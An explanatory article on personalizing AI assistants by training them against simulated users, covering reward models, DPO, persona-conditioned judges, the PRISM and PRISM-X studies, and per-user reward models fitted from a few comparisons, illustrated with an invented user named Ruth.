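# Training AI assistants against language-model simulations of one user's judgments

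## Why a model of the user stands in for the user's own feedback

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude starts as a large language model, a program trained to continue text, and becomes an assistant through further training. In part of that training, people read two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer, and the developer adjusts the model until it produces more answers of the kind they pick. Developers usually pool the choices of many people and give everyone the same assistant.

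Some researchers want to fit an assistant to one person, but hardly anyone will judge enough answers to train a model. The researchers therefore use a second model, called a simulated user, to predict which answer the person would pick. They give this model a description of the person, or fit it to a few of the person's past choices, and then train the assistant on its predictions.

### Training on preferences

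Ruth, an invented user, likes short answers and wants sources. She asks an assistant whether green tea lowers blood pressure, and it shows her two answers, one of three sentences with a link to a medical review and one of five paragraphs with no link. Ruth picks the short one. The record of her choice (the prompt, the answer she picked, and the answer she passed over) is a comparison. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses such comparisons as training data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the textbook account.

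The developer first trains a reward model. This is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into one number, the score r. A formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 ties scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores each have a predicted 50 per cent chance of being chosen, while a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73 per cent chance and a lead of two gives it 88. Training adjusts the scores so that the formula assigns high probability to the choices people made, by minimizing −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all the comparisons. Adding ten points to both answers' scores leaves every prediction the same, so a score of 7 is meaningful only when compared with another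 score for the same prompt.

The assistant itself goes by the name of policy in this literature: a rule π that turns a prompt x into probabilities over possible answers y. The policy now writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm maximizes

average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

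Here π_ref is the starting model, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from it. The divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for an answer to the starting model's, averaged over the policy's own answers. Developers include this penalty because the reward model only approximates what people like. A policy trained too hard to raise the score can produce answers that score well but that nobody likes, which researchers call overoptimization.

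The number β sets how heavily the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference policy, π_ref. In the exact solution, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). With β = 1, a one-point lead in reward multiplies an answer's odds against its rival by about 2.7. Halving β raises that factor to about 7.4.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not need a separate reward model. Solving the last formula for r gives β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference. The developer can therefore put the policy's own probabilities into the loss and train on comparisons alone, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one. Lambert finds DPO much simpler to run than reinforcement learning, and "a hair behind" it in results.

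In best-of-n selection, which involves no training, the assistant writes n answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score.

A developer can also replace the scoring function with a language-model judge, which is an ordinary language model prompted to say which of two answers to a question is better. Lambert reprints a well-known judge prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. It includes instructions to give a short explanation before the verdict and not to favour an answer for its length or position, and it allows a tie. Many developers now use such verdicts as they would use human comparisons, to train a reward model or to run DPO.

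### One person's share of the feedback

The usual remedy for a shortage of feedback is pooled training, which combines many users' comparisons without regard to who made them. This works poorly when people disagree. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes the simplest case, in which one user prefers a formal answer to a casual one and another prefers the reverse. The pooled reward model then scores the two answers about the same, which helps neither user.

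When annotators split unevenly, the minority fares worse. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, supposes that 60 per cent of annotators like direct answers and 40 per cent like caveats. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to those choices gives directness a lead of about 0.4 points, since σ(0.4) is roughly 0.6, and the policy then leans toward directness for everybody. Gârbacea concludes that pooled training serves a hypothetical "average user", based on a few thousand annotators, in products used by billions of people.

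This is a position paper, and it may overstate what pooling loses. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that people with different tastes also tend to ask different things. A pooled model can learn which style goes with which sort of question, and so fit a user somewhat without knowing who the user is. That would not help Ruth much with the green tea question, because plenty of people who ask it want the five paragraphs.

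So there is reason to want a reward of her own, and researchers in the field plan for each user to give very little data. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested its method on visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from unnamed models, and on annotators who compared summaries of Reddit posts in the Reddit TLDR dataset. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) used the same summaries and PRISM, a collection of conversations between people and language models (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). The table compares the amounts of data in these studies with the amounts for two general-purpose assistants that Lambert describes: InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, and Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

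| Whose feedback | Amount |
|---|---|
| One new Chatbot Arena user (Xu and colleagues) | 12 comparisons |
| One Chatbot Arena user already in the training data (Xu and colleagues) | 25 comparisons |
| One PRISM participant, on average (Kirk and colleagues) | about 46 scored answers |
| One new Reddit TLDR annotator (*One Adapts to Any*) | 50 comparisons |
| One Reddit TLDR annotator already in the training data (*One Adapts to Any*) | 100 or 150 comparisons |
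| InstructGPT's reward model, all labelers together (Lambert) | 33,000 prompts, with 4 to 9 ranked answers each |
| Tülu 3 (Lambert) | about 1 million comparisons |

The Reddit figures are deliberately small, to mimic a user who has given little feedback. Even so, the gap is several orders of magnitude. Ruth would need about eight years to make a million comparisons, working forty hours a week at one comparison a minute. Language models, not people, judged the comparisons for Tülu 3.

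The timing of the answers is a problem as well as their number. During reinforcement learning, the policy keeps writing new answers, and each one needs a score before training can continue. InstructGPT's policy worked through 31,000 further prompts in this way. Ruth cannot be present throughout training to score the answers, and she cannot score them beforehand because they do not exist yet. Older comparisons are a poor substitute because, according to Lambert, preference data works best when the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one.

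Asking the user for more feedback can burden her, and it costs more than asking a language model. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which proposes a way of learning from separate comparisons, acknowledges that supplying them "can be burdensome and may feel unnecessary" to the user. Lambert puts the price of one human comparison at a dollar or more, and one from a language model at less than a cent.

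Lambert's rule of thumb is that human feedback is noisy but has little bias, while AI feedback has little noise but a lot of bias. Ruth will sometimes click the wrong answer, but those mistakes average out over many comparisons. If a simulated Ruth mistakenly counts a link to any blog as a source, the same mistake will recur throughout its verdicts, and collecting more of them won't correct it.

### Two ways to build a simulated user

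The quickest stand-in is a persona-conditioned judge, a language-model judge whose prompt includes a persona (a written description of a user) and asks which answer that user would prefer. For Ruth, the persona might be a single sentence about short answers and sources. The judge can start at once because it needs no comparisons from her. Its accuracy depends on whether the description is right and whether the language model can work out from it what such a person would choose.

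A per-user reward model starts from her choices. Xu and colleagues write the score as r(x, y, u), with the user u as one more input, and leave the rest of the Bradley-Terry formula as it was:

P(u prefers A to B) = σ(r(x, A, u) − r(x, B, u))

Twelve comparisons are too few to train a whole language model, so these methods share most of the model among all users and fit only a small part to each. With so few comparisons, it can also be unclear why the user preferred an answer. In the green-tea example, the answer Ruth picked was both shorter and sourced. If all her comparisons are like that, a model that always predicts she will pick the shorter answer fits them perfectly. But if she was choosing answers for their sources, that model will predict the wrong choice when the sourced answer is longer.

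Some systems mix the approaches. *P-GenRM* (2026) trains a language model to act as a personalized judge and feeds it the user's history.

Whichever stand-in the developer builds, it takes its place in the same loop:

1. Ruth leaves some data behind: a description of herself, old chats, a few comparisons.
2. The developer builds a simulated Ruth from them.
3. The policy writes several answers to each of many prompts, and the simulated Ruth gives verdicts on them.
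4. The developer trains the policy on the verdicts, by reinforcement learning or DPO. (Or the developer leaves the policy alone and uses the simulated Ruth for best-of-n selection.)
5. The real Ruth uses the assistant, and her reactions can go back into the data.

*P-GenRM* carries out the first four steps. It trains a policy with DPO and with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that grades each answer against other answers to the same prompt.

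Studies tend to leave out step five. Kirk and colleagues observe in PRISM-X that public research usually tests personalization methods on users simulated by a language model. In one of the tests in *P-GenRM*, even the ranking treated as correct came from language models. Six models wrote the answers, and three others scored them against criteria for each user to produce the ranking. A simulated user that does well on this test agrees with other language models, but it may not agree with the person. Checking that requires data from real people who both judged answers and described themselves.

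### PRISM and PRISM-X

Much of the evidence of that kind comes from PRISM. In November and December 2023, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through the crowdwork site Prolific. Participants first filled in a survey about their age, education, religion and other background details. In it, they also wrote in their own words how an AI model should always behave (the researchers call this text a "constitution"), described their values, and rated how important qualities such as factual accuracy and creativity were to them.

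Participants then talked to language models from a set of 21. Each participant was asked to have six conversations: two about anything, two about something that mattered to their values, and two about something controversial where they lived. The participant wrote an opening prompt, saw up to four answers from different models, and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it. The conversation continued with the top-rated model, which gave two answers at every turn for the participant to rate. This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored answers, each linked to the rater's profile. Two scored answers to the same prompt make a comparison, so four answers can yield up to six comparisons.

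PRISM has limits that matter for personalization. All the participants spoke English, and the sample leans white, Western and educated. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that a slider demands more thought than a simple choice and so adds noise to each person's scores. They also told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer to keep length from swaying the ratings. As a result, a preference like Ruth's for short answers could hardly show up in the data.

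Two years later, in September 2025, 530 of the participants, from 52 countries, came back for PRISM-X. Each compared four assistants without knowing which was which:

- **Generic:** Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, as it comes.
- **Pooled:** the same model after DPO on the PRISM participants' comparisons, all together.
- **Personalized by training:** the same model after a variant of DPO that also learns a short string of numbers for each participant, which goes in front of the prompt.
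- **Personalized by prompt:** a Llama model, small or large, whose instructions contained either the participant's demographic details alone or those details with a summary of their preferences that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had written.

The participants went through four rounds, one for each of PRISM's three kinds of conversation and a new one about emotional wellbeing. In each round they typed one prompt, saw the four assistants' answers side by side and picked a favourite. They then talked with all four for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100 and said what they would pay for a weekly subscription.

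Kirk and colleagues also ran a twin experiment in which GPT-4o played each participant. Its prompt contained the person's demographics, their self-written constitution and the description of their values, which made GPT-4o a persona-conditioned judge. In one version, it read the real person's four conversations and ranked the assistants. In a harder version, it received only the subject of the round, talked to all four assistants itself and then ranked them.

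People are not perfectly consistent, so the researchers needed a fair standard for the simulation. They turned each participant's ratings into a ranking and compared it with the ranking the same person gave directly in the same round. The agreement between the two is the self-consistency ceiling.

The personalized assistant learned from the participants' real choices, and none of the four assistants was trained on GPT-4o's verdicts. PRISM-X therefore tests two parts of the loop separately: whether fitting an assistant to one person's choices pleases that person, and whether a language model given a description of the person can predict their choices.

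## Judges prompted with a description of the user

In PRISM-X's twin experiment, GPT-4o read a description of each participant and ranked four assistants on that person's behalf. A persona-conditioned judge that supplies training data has a smaller task, comparing two answers, but repeats it thousands of times.

### One verdict, step by step

The developer starts from a template. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, used one with blanks for the user's profile, the question, and the answers of two assistants, A and B. The judge has to pick the answer the user would most likely prefer and state its certainty from 1 to 100. A prompt of this kind for Ruth, with one of her earlier choices added, could look like this:

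> Decide which of two answers this user would prefer. Go by the user's preferences, not your own.
>
> User: Ruth, 61, a retired bookkeeper. She likes short answers and wants sources.
>
> Earlier choice: On whether green tea lowers blood pressure, Ruth preferred three sentences with a link to a medical review over five paragraphs with no link.
>
> New question: Does magnesium help you sleep?
>
> Answer A: Probably a little, if you are short of it. Most people get enough from food.
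>
> Answer B: (four paragraphs on the evidence, with links to two reviews of clinical trials)
>
> Explain in a sentence or two which answer Ruth would prefer. Then write A or B, and your certainty from 1 (a guess) to 100 (the description settles it).

A real prompt would contain answer B in full. The judge might reply that Ruth wants sources and only B has them, then write "B" and "60". A few lines of code extract the letter and the number. If the code can't find them, it prompts the judge again; Dong and colleagues allowed up to four more attempts.

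This verdict is hard because A is short, B has sources, and the green-tea choice doesn't show whether Ruth cares more about brevity or sources.

A language model chooses each word based on the words before it, so an explanation can influence the verdict only if it comes first. The template in *EpiPersona* (2026) therefore puts a brief explanation before the choice of "First" or "Second". Judges also tend to favour an answer for its position, so Dong and colleagues shuffled the order of the answers. Shuffling cancels this bias over many verdicts, but the bias can still make any single verdict wrong.

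For DPO, the judge only has to choose between responses, but for reinforcement learning it has to score them. If the judge also states how certain it is, the developer can discard doubtful verdicts. Letting the judge declare a tie works less well for this purpose, because Dong and colleagues found that models rarely choose that option.

### What to put in the prompt

In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) compared judges prompted with different kinds of information about the user. They tested the judges on real people's choices from PRISM and Chatbot Arena, keeping only questions that seemed open to personalization and pairs of answers on which five language-model judges disagreed strongly. This selection makes the test hard, and random guessing scores 50 per cent. *P-GenRM* includes a similar comparison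 on the same benchmark.

The table gives the percentage of PRISM choices that each judge predicted correctly. The Llama 3.3 figures come from Ryan and colleagues and the Llama 3.1 figures from *P-GenRM*.

| What the model had to go on | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 54.4 | 54.0 |
| Demographics | 53.9 | 54.2 |
| Notes about the user from earlier chats | 54.2 | not tested |
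| A written persona | 53.8 | not tested |
| Examples of the user's own verdicts | 57.8 | 57.1 |
| A persona and examples | 57.0 | 58.2 |
| Pooled training, nothing about the user | 63.5 | 63.4 |

Adding demographics or personas to the prompt made almost no difference to accuracy, while adding examples of the user's own verdicts raised it by about three points. Ryan and colleagues suggest that examples carry nuances that a persona leaves out. One of the smaller models, Llama 3.2 3B, was an exception, as demographics raised its accuracy from 51.7 to 55.0 per cent, more than any other prompt did.

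The last row is the least favorable to this approach. Ryan and colleagues' pooled reward model beat every prompted judge. It was trained on thousands of comparisons from the same two sources and had learned what people there tend to like. Ryan and colleagues advise developers who have such data to train on it first and personalize afterwards.

A language model inferred the personas in the table from a handful of choices, and a user's own words might work better. *P-GenRM* reports a test of this on a different sample of PRISM, with OpenAI's reasoning model o3 as the judge. Without information about the user, o3 predicted 62.4 per cent of choices correctly. Accuracy rose to 63.3 per cent with the participant's demographics, 63.2 with their self-description, and 64.2 with their statement of how an AI should behave. The best combination, of that statement with an inferred persona and the participant's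 ratings of qualities such as factuality, reached 66.2. These small gains may overstate how much the descriptions help, because the prompts that contained them also included some of the user's past choices.

More information about a user can also make a judge less accurate. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave reward models up to ten of a user's past questions, along with the user's own account of the background to each. The models ranged from small open ones to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1. On average, they were less accurate with this history than with no profile. Accuracy recovered, and often rose above the no-profile level, when a separate model first turned the history into a list of criteria for the current question. Past questions show what a person was curious about, but they are only indirect evidence of which of two answers that person would pick. Ma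 and colleagues also point out that ordinary reward models are not trained on such histories.

### Judges that write out criteria before they score

*P-GenRM*, from Alibaba's Qwen team, trains a judge to write its own user persona and scoring criteria. The judge is a generative reward model, which means it writes text that ends in a score. It receives a few of the user's past choices, the new question and the two answers. It writes a persona suited to the situation, a list of criteria with percentage weights, and a mark from 1 to 10 for each answer on each criterion. Each answer's score is the weighted sum of its marks.

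Suppose the judge, scoring answers for Ruth, gives sources 60 per cent of the weight and brevity 40 per cent. Of two answers about magnesium, A gets 1 for sources and 10 for brevity, for a total of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.6. B gets 9 and 3, for a total of 6.6, and wins. If the weights are reversed, A wins by 6.4 to 5.4. The marks are easy to agree on, but the verdict depends on weights that the judge had to infer.

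Training has three stages. First, o3 writes example evaluations, and the judge learns to imitate those that survive a filter for quality. Next comes reinforcement learning, with the reward

R = 0.5 × (process score) + 1 × (outcome score)

The outcome score is 1 if the answer the user chose gets the higher mark, and 0 otherwise. Another language model assigns the process score, between 0 and 1, based on how well the evaluation covers the user's stated preferences. For users who stated none, a language model makes up a plausible list from their choices. In the last stage, the developers gradually add more of the difficult pairs and reward only the outcome.

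With Llama 3.1 8B as the starting point, the judge's accuracy on the Chatbot Arena users rose from 56.4 per cent before training to 66.8 after the first stage, 71.1 after the second and 72.7 after the third. On PRISM it rose from 52.0 to 65.3 per cent. Pooled reward models of the same size scored 67.2 per cent on Chatbot Arena and 63.3 on PRISM, so the trained judge beat them by 5.5 and 2.0 points respectively.

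The weights can change with the subject. When one PRISM user asked for music recommendations, the judge gave creativity 10 per cent of the weight. When the same user asked whether people are responsible for their immoral actions, the judge dropped creativity and gave "philosophical engagement" 15 per cent. This flexibility is an advantage over a fixed persona, but the written reasoning is not always a reliable guide to the score. In the second example, the judge wrote that the user's concern for values "jumps to 30" on ethical topics, but gave values a weight of 5.

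The judge infers the weights afresh each time, so it can do this several times and average the scores. *P-GenRM* adds evaluations based on the choices of similar users, found by sorting all users into 50 clusters. Combining sixteen evaluations from the user's own history with eight from similar users raised accuracy to 75.9 per cent on Chatbot Arena and 68.1 per cent on PRISM. Using only the eight from similar users gave 66.9 and 57.7 per cent, so these evaluations are useful mainly as an addition to the user's own.

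The method is slower than a reward model that outputs a number directly, which matters when a policy needs scores for many thousands of answers. It also needs about three past choices from each user. On Chatbot Arena, accuracy was 59.8 per cent with one past choice, 64.6 with two and 72.7 with three, and a fourth did not improve it.

### One person's verdicts and reasons

In *PersonaJudge*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected people's reasons as well as their choices. They recruited 32 professional annotators to compare answers from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, a public collection of conversations with an assistant. One task was to choose the more helpful answer, and the other was to choose the more harmless one. Each task had 21 annotators (ten people did both), and each annotator gave 100 verdicts per task, for a total of 4,200. Annotators could always answer "neutral".

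While the annotators worked, the software logged their mouse movements, clicks, scrolling and pauses. Afterwards they watched a replay of their session and explained aloud how they had reached each verdict.

For each annotator and task, He and colleagues set aside 40 verdicts as a stock of examples and tested the simulation on the other 60. The prompt contained no written persona. It told the model to follow the pattern in the person's examples and not to apply its own criteria. The simulation then ran in two rounds:

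1. The model sees examples of the person being neutral and of the person having a preference, and decides whether they would have any preference about the new pair. If not, the verdict is "neutral".
2. If so, the model sees examples in which the person did prefer one answer, and decides which of the new answers they would pick.

He and colleagues tested 64 combinations: one, two, four or eight examples per round, with or without the reasons, with or without the telemetry, on each of four models from 2024 and 2025. For comparison, they ran a non-personalized judge through the same two rounds with no examples. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each version matched the annotator's own verdict.

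| Judge | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess among three verdicts | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Non-personalized judge, average of four models | 45.2 | 49.6 |
| Personalized, average of all 64 combinations | 48.0 | 51.0 |
| Examples with verdicts only | 48.9 | 50.1 |
| Verdicts and telemetry | 45.7 | 49.2 |
| Verdicts and reasons | 50.5 | 53.7 |
| Verdicts, reasons and telemetry | 46.9 | 51.0 |
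| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no examples | 48.2 | 50.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, eight examples with reasons | 58.1 | 55.8 |

The study's best-known figure, a gain of 9.9 points, is the difference between the last two rows on harmlessness. It comes from one of the strongest of the 64 combinations. After a correction for multiple testing, only three combinations significantly beat the non-personalized judge on harmlessness, and none did on helpfulness. The average gains, 2.8 and 1.4 points, better indicate what a developer could expect without searching for the right settings.

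Part of the gain comes from knowing the person. When He and colleagues swapped in examples from other annotators, accuracy dropped by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness. In about a fifth of cases, an annotator disagreed with the majority of the three people who judged the same pair. The simulation matched the dissenter in 37 per cent of these cases on harmlessness and 36 per cent on helpfulness. He and colleagues stress the contrast with predicting the majority view, which would score zero here, but a random guess would score 33 per cent.

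Always predicting the verdict a person gives most often worked about as well as the simulation. The simulation was 1.9 points worse than this much simpler rule on harmlessness and 4.2 points better on helpfulness, and neither difference was significant. The study's design may have hurt the simulation's performance. The simple rule uses how often the person is neutral, but He and colleagues balanced the first-round examples between neutral verdicts and preferences wherever they could, so the examples didn't show that frequency.

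#### Why reasons helped and telemetry hurt

He and his colleagues think the reasons helped because they put the person's criteria into words, the form a language model can use best. If Ruth had explained her green-tea choice by saying, "I'll read a long answer if I can check it, but I don't trust a short one with no source", the judge would have had enough information to choose the longer answer about magnesium.

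Such remarks take a long time to collect. An annotator took just under a minute to give a verdict and about five more minutes to explain it, so recording reasons for eight examples would take Ruth about forty minutes. Annotators also gave their explanations after the fact, so some may be rationalizations.

Telemetry takes no effort from the annotator, but in this study adding it to verdicts and reasons lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on harmlessness and 2.7 on helpfulness. The model received it as a raw list of events, with screen coordinates and timestamps. A long pause over an answer might mean interest, confusion or an interruption, and the meaning varies between people. He and colleagues limit their conclusion to this raw format and say that a summary, such as the total time spent on each answer, could work better.

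#### Who was hard to simulate

Accuracy for individual annotators, averaged over all the combinations, ranged from 38 to 57 per cent on harmlessness and from 39 to 66 per cent on helpfulness. People who often chose "neutral" were harder to simulate. The correlation between neutral verdicts and accuracy was −0.89 on helpfulness and −0.27 on harmlessness. People who often disagreed with the other annotators were also harder to simulate on both tasks.

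The problem with neutral verdicts begins with the models, which gave them far less often than the annotators did. The annotators were neutral in 44 per cent of harmlessness verdicts and 31 per cent of helpfulness verdicts. The non-personalized judges were neutral in at most 4 per cent, even though the first round asked only about neutrality. Adding examples from the person raised the figure to between 10 and 20 per cent.

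During training, a simulated user will report preferences the real user doesn't have. If the real user likes two answers equally, the judge will usually still pick a winner, and the assistant will learn from that false preference. He et al. didn't ask annotators to repeat their judgments later, so we can't tell how much of the remaining error came from the annotators' own inconsistency.

### When the description has no bearing on the question

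An accurate persona can still lack the information a judge needs to predict the user's preference. Dong and colleagues call this persona sparsity. For example, knowing that someone is a doctor reveals little about which drinks they like. Suppose Ruth asks for a toast for her niece's wedding and gets two drafts of equal length, one funny and one tender. Her description contains nothing relevant to the choice, but the judge must still answer A or B, so it picks the draft it would rate higher for anyone. Unless the judge also reports low certainty, its verdict looks the same as one based on knowledge of Ruth.

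A judge prompted with a description of a user can agree with that user most of the time while having learned very little about them, and this probably happens often. Dong and colleagues tested judges on PRISM with and without the description, and accuracy was 72.8 per cent with it and 68.5 without. They explain that in many PRISM pairs, one answer is clearly better, and a judge can spot it without knowing who is asking. The description made a somewhat larger difference on OpinionQA, a set of opinion survey questions, where it raised accuracy from 57.5 to 63.5 per cent.

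Other studies changed the persona and checked whether the judgments changed too. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) compared simulated preferences about visual designs with those of real people. Generic personas with no features produced "remarkably similar" preferences to detailed personas based on the real participants. The simulated users didn't reject all the options or mention personal dislikes, and many of their justifications read like general design guidelines. *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026) tested models that rated the relevance of search results. Adding a persona changed most models' judgments little and did not consistently improve agreement with human raters. This is weaker evidence about personal preferences, because judging relevance leaves less room for taste than judging a wedding toast.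 Even when a description does change a model's judgments, it may make them less accurate, since demographic details can move predictions away from a group's real judgments as well as toward them (*LLM-as-a-Demographic*, 2026).

A further error is that a judge asked directly how well an answer suits the user can give credit for personalization that isn't there. *APM* (2026) tested this using gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the judge. The judge rated a large Qwen model's answers 16 to 30 per cent higher for personalization than a small one's, although neither model had any information about the user. Telling a model to write as if it knew the user well also raised its scores, even though it still had no such information. An answer that opens with "Since you like to check the evidence, Ruth" could therefore earn credit even if it cited no sources.

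## Reward models fitted to one user from a few comparisons

Researchers train most of a per-user reward model on other people's judgments, then use the user's own dozen or so comparisons to fit only a few parameters.

The plainest way to do this is a weighted sum:

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + … + w_K φ_K(x, y)

Each φ is a feature, a function that scores an answer for one quality, such as brevity. All users share the same features. The weights w_u belong to user u alone and express how much each quality counts for that person. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability that u prefers answer A to answer B becomes

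σ(w_u · (φ(x, A) − φ(x, B)))

The features are fixed before a new user arrives, so only that user's K weights need to be fitted. Fitting them is ordinary logistic regression, a small and well-understood calculation.

### What three comparisons leave open

Suppose there are two features, brevity and sourcing, and in each of three comparisons Ruth picked the answer that was one point ahead on both. Weights of (2, 0) would mean that she cares only about brevity. They put her chosen answer ahead by 2 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 2 points, which gives each of her choices a probability of σ(2) = 0.88. Weights of (0, 2), which would mean that she cares only about sourcing, give the same probability, as do (1, 1) and any other pair that adds up to 2. Statisticians call such weights unidentifiable, because data of this kind fit them all equally well.

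The predictions differ when Ruth asks about magnesium and the short answer is the one without sources. That answer scores one point higher on brevity and one point lower on sourcing. Weights of (2, 0) on brevity and sourcing predict with probability 0.88 that she will pick it, and weights of (0, 2) predict 0.12. A hundred more comparisons like her first three would give a precise estimate of the sum of the weights but would not show how to divide it between brevity and sourcing.

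Ruth's comparisons don't determine how the total of 2 is split between the two weights, so the fit needs another criterion. A common default is to penalise the sum of the squared weights. Of the pairs that add up to 2, (1, 1) has the smallest sum of squares, so the penalty favours an even split and the prediction for magnesium is 0.50.

Data from other users can supply a better default, known as a prior. Suppose that four in five earlier users who chose as Ruth did had weights of (0, 2), and the fifth had (2, 0). Ruth's choices fit both equally well, so the odds stay at four to one. The chance that she picks the short answer is then 0.8 × 0.12 + 0.2 × 0.88 = 0.27. This is a sensible guess, but it is based on other people who made the same choices. If Ruth's weights are in fact (2, 0), her three comparisons will not reveal the mistake.

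One well-chosen question would help more. If Ruth compares a short, unsourced answer with a long, sourced one and picks the sourced one, the odds on (0, 2) rise from 4 to 1 to about 30 to 1, because her choice is 7.4 times as likely under those weights as under (2, 0). If she picks the short one, the odds become nearly 2 to 1 in favour of (2, 0).

### Learning the features

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) starts from an existing reward model. Just before its final layer, this model turns a prompt and an answer into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers. LoRe learns a matrix that converts the embedding into a handful of feature scores, and at the same time learns weights on those scores for each user in the training data. For a new user, it freezes the matrix and fits only the weights. Recommender systems use the same idea to predict someone's film ratings from a few they have given.

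LoRe's weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. In the two-feature example, every allowed pair of weights would give each of Ruth's three choices the same probability, 0.73, so her comparisons would provide no information about which weights fit her best.

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) use the same formula in PReF, the method they present in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. They let the weights take any value but penalize large ones. They found that learning features and weights together is unstable and that the results depend on the random starting values, so they start from a standard decomposition of the table of who preferred which answer.

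That table is hard to obtain because many people must judge the same pairs. PRISM's participants each wrote their own prompts, so Shenfeld and colleagues had language models play users and add 50 preferences for each prompt. Their PRISM results are therefore largely about simulated people.

A learned feature need not correspond to a single trait such as brevity, because different features and weights can produce the same rewards. Doubling every feature score and halving every weight leaves the rewards unchanged, as does mixing the features together and adjusting the weights to undo the mixing. When Shenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name PReF's features, its labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness". These were close to the traits the researchers had assigned to the role-played users in the training data.

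Features may be easier to reweight for a new person if each does a distinct job. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) tested this on reward models made of several scoring heads, or experts, with a router that weights them for each prompt. Under ordinary training, the router spread its weight almost evenly and the experts behaved much alike. Wang and colleagues then added penalties that pushed the router to rely on few experts for any one prompt but use all of them overall, and that discouraged correlation between the experts' scores.

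The router was refitted to new preferences with 50 examples from the RPR benchmark. The model trained with penalties to keep its experts distinct gained 25.8 points in accuracy, compared with 9.6 for the same design without the penalties. In a separate test on general preferences, the penalties lowered the score by between two and three points.

### Borrowing from other users

Variational preference learning, or VPL, replaces the weights with a hidden vector z. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train an encoder that reads a few of a user's comparisons and returns a distribution over z, meaning a best guess with a spread around it. The reward model takes z as an extra input. The two networks learn together by maximizing

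average log P(choice | z) − KL(q(z | comparisons) ‖ p(z))

The first term is high when values of z drawn from the encoder's distribution q predict the user's choices. The KL term keeps q near the prior p(z), so that a few comparisons cannot move it far. The same measure is used to keep a policy near its starting model. Given Ruth's three choices, a well-trained encoder should return a distribution wide enough to cover both the brevity-lover and the source-checker. Averaging over that distribution gives a cautious prediction, much like the 0.27 above.

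Comparisons determine only the difference between two scores, so the rewards VPL learns can differ greatly in scale from user to user. This disrupts reinforcement learning across many users, so Poddar and colleagues bound the scores.

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* criticizes weighted-sum methods for using a single set of weights without measuring uncertainty. This criticism fits LoRe better than PReF, which tracks uncertainty while choosing questions.

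Another approach predicts a new user's preferences without fitting anything to that user. *Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) trains a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to predict preferences from examples. At each training step, the network receives some of one group's preferences and predicts the rest. After training on many groups, it can predict a new group's preferences from examples given as input. This resembles putting past choices in a judge's prompt, but the network reads embeddings instead of text, ignores the order of the examples and is trained only for this task.

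Zhao and colleagues built the method, GPO, for survey opinions. It beat the best alternative by an average of 7.1 per cent across 22 US demographic groups and 8.4 per cent across 14 countries. They also tried it on individuals. Other researchers later adapted it to comparisons made by a single user.

*One Adapts to Any* returns to the weighted sum and concentrates on where the fitting starts. Its method, Meta Reward Modeling, rehearses the arrival of a new user over and over:

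1. It takes a user from the training data and starts from a shared set of weights, w₀.
2. It adjusts the weights by one gradient step, a small move in the direction that best improves the fit, on a tenth of that user's comparisons.
3. It tests the adjusted weights on the other nine tenths.
4. It changes w₀ and the features so that the same small adjustment would have worked better, with extra emphasis on the users it predicted worst.

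In Ruth's case, suppose the starting weights w₀ are (0.2, 1.2), because most earlier users cared more about sources. Her chosen answers led by one point on both features, so each gradient step raises both weights by the same amount. The gap between the weights stays at 1, and the predicted chance that she picks the short magnesium answer stays at σ(−1) = 0.27 no matter how many steps follow. Training on her comparisons raises the predicted probability that she prefers short, sourced answers, but the starting weights alone determine which quality the model favors when the two conflict.

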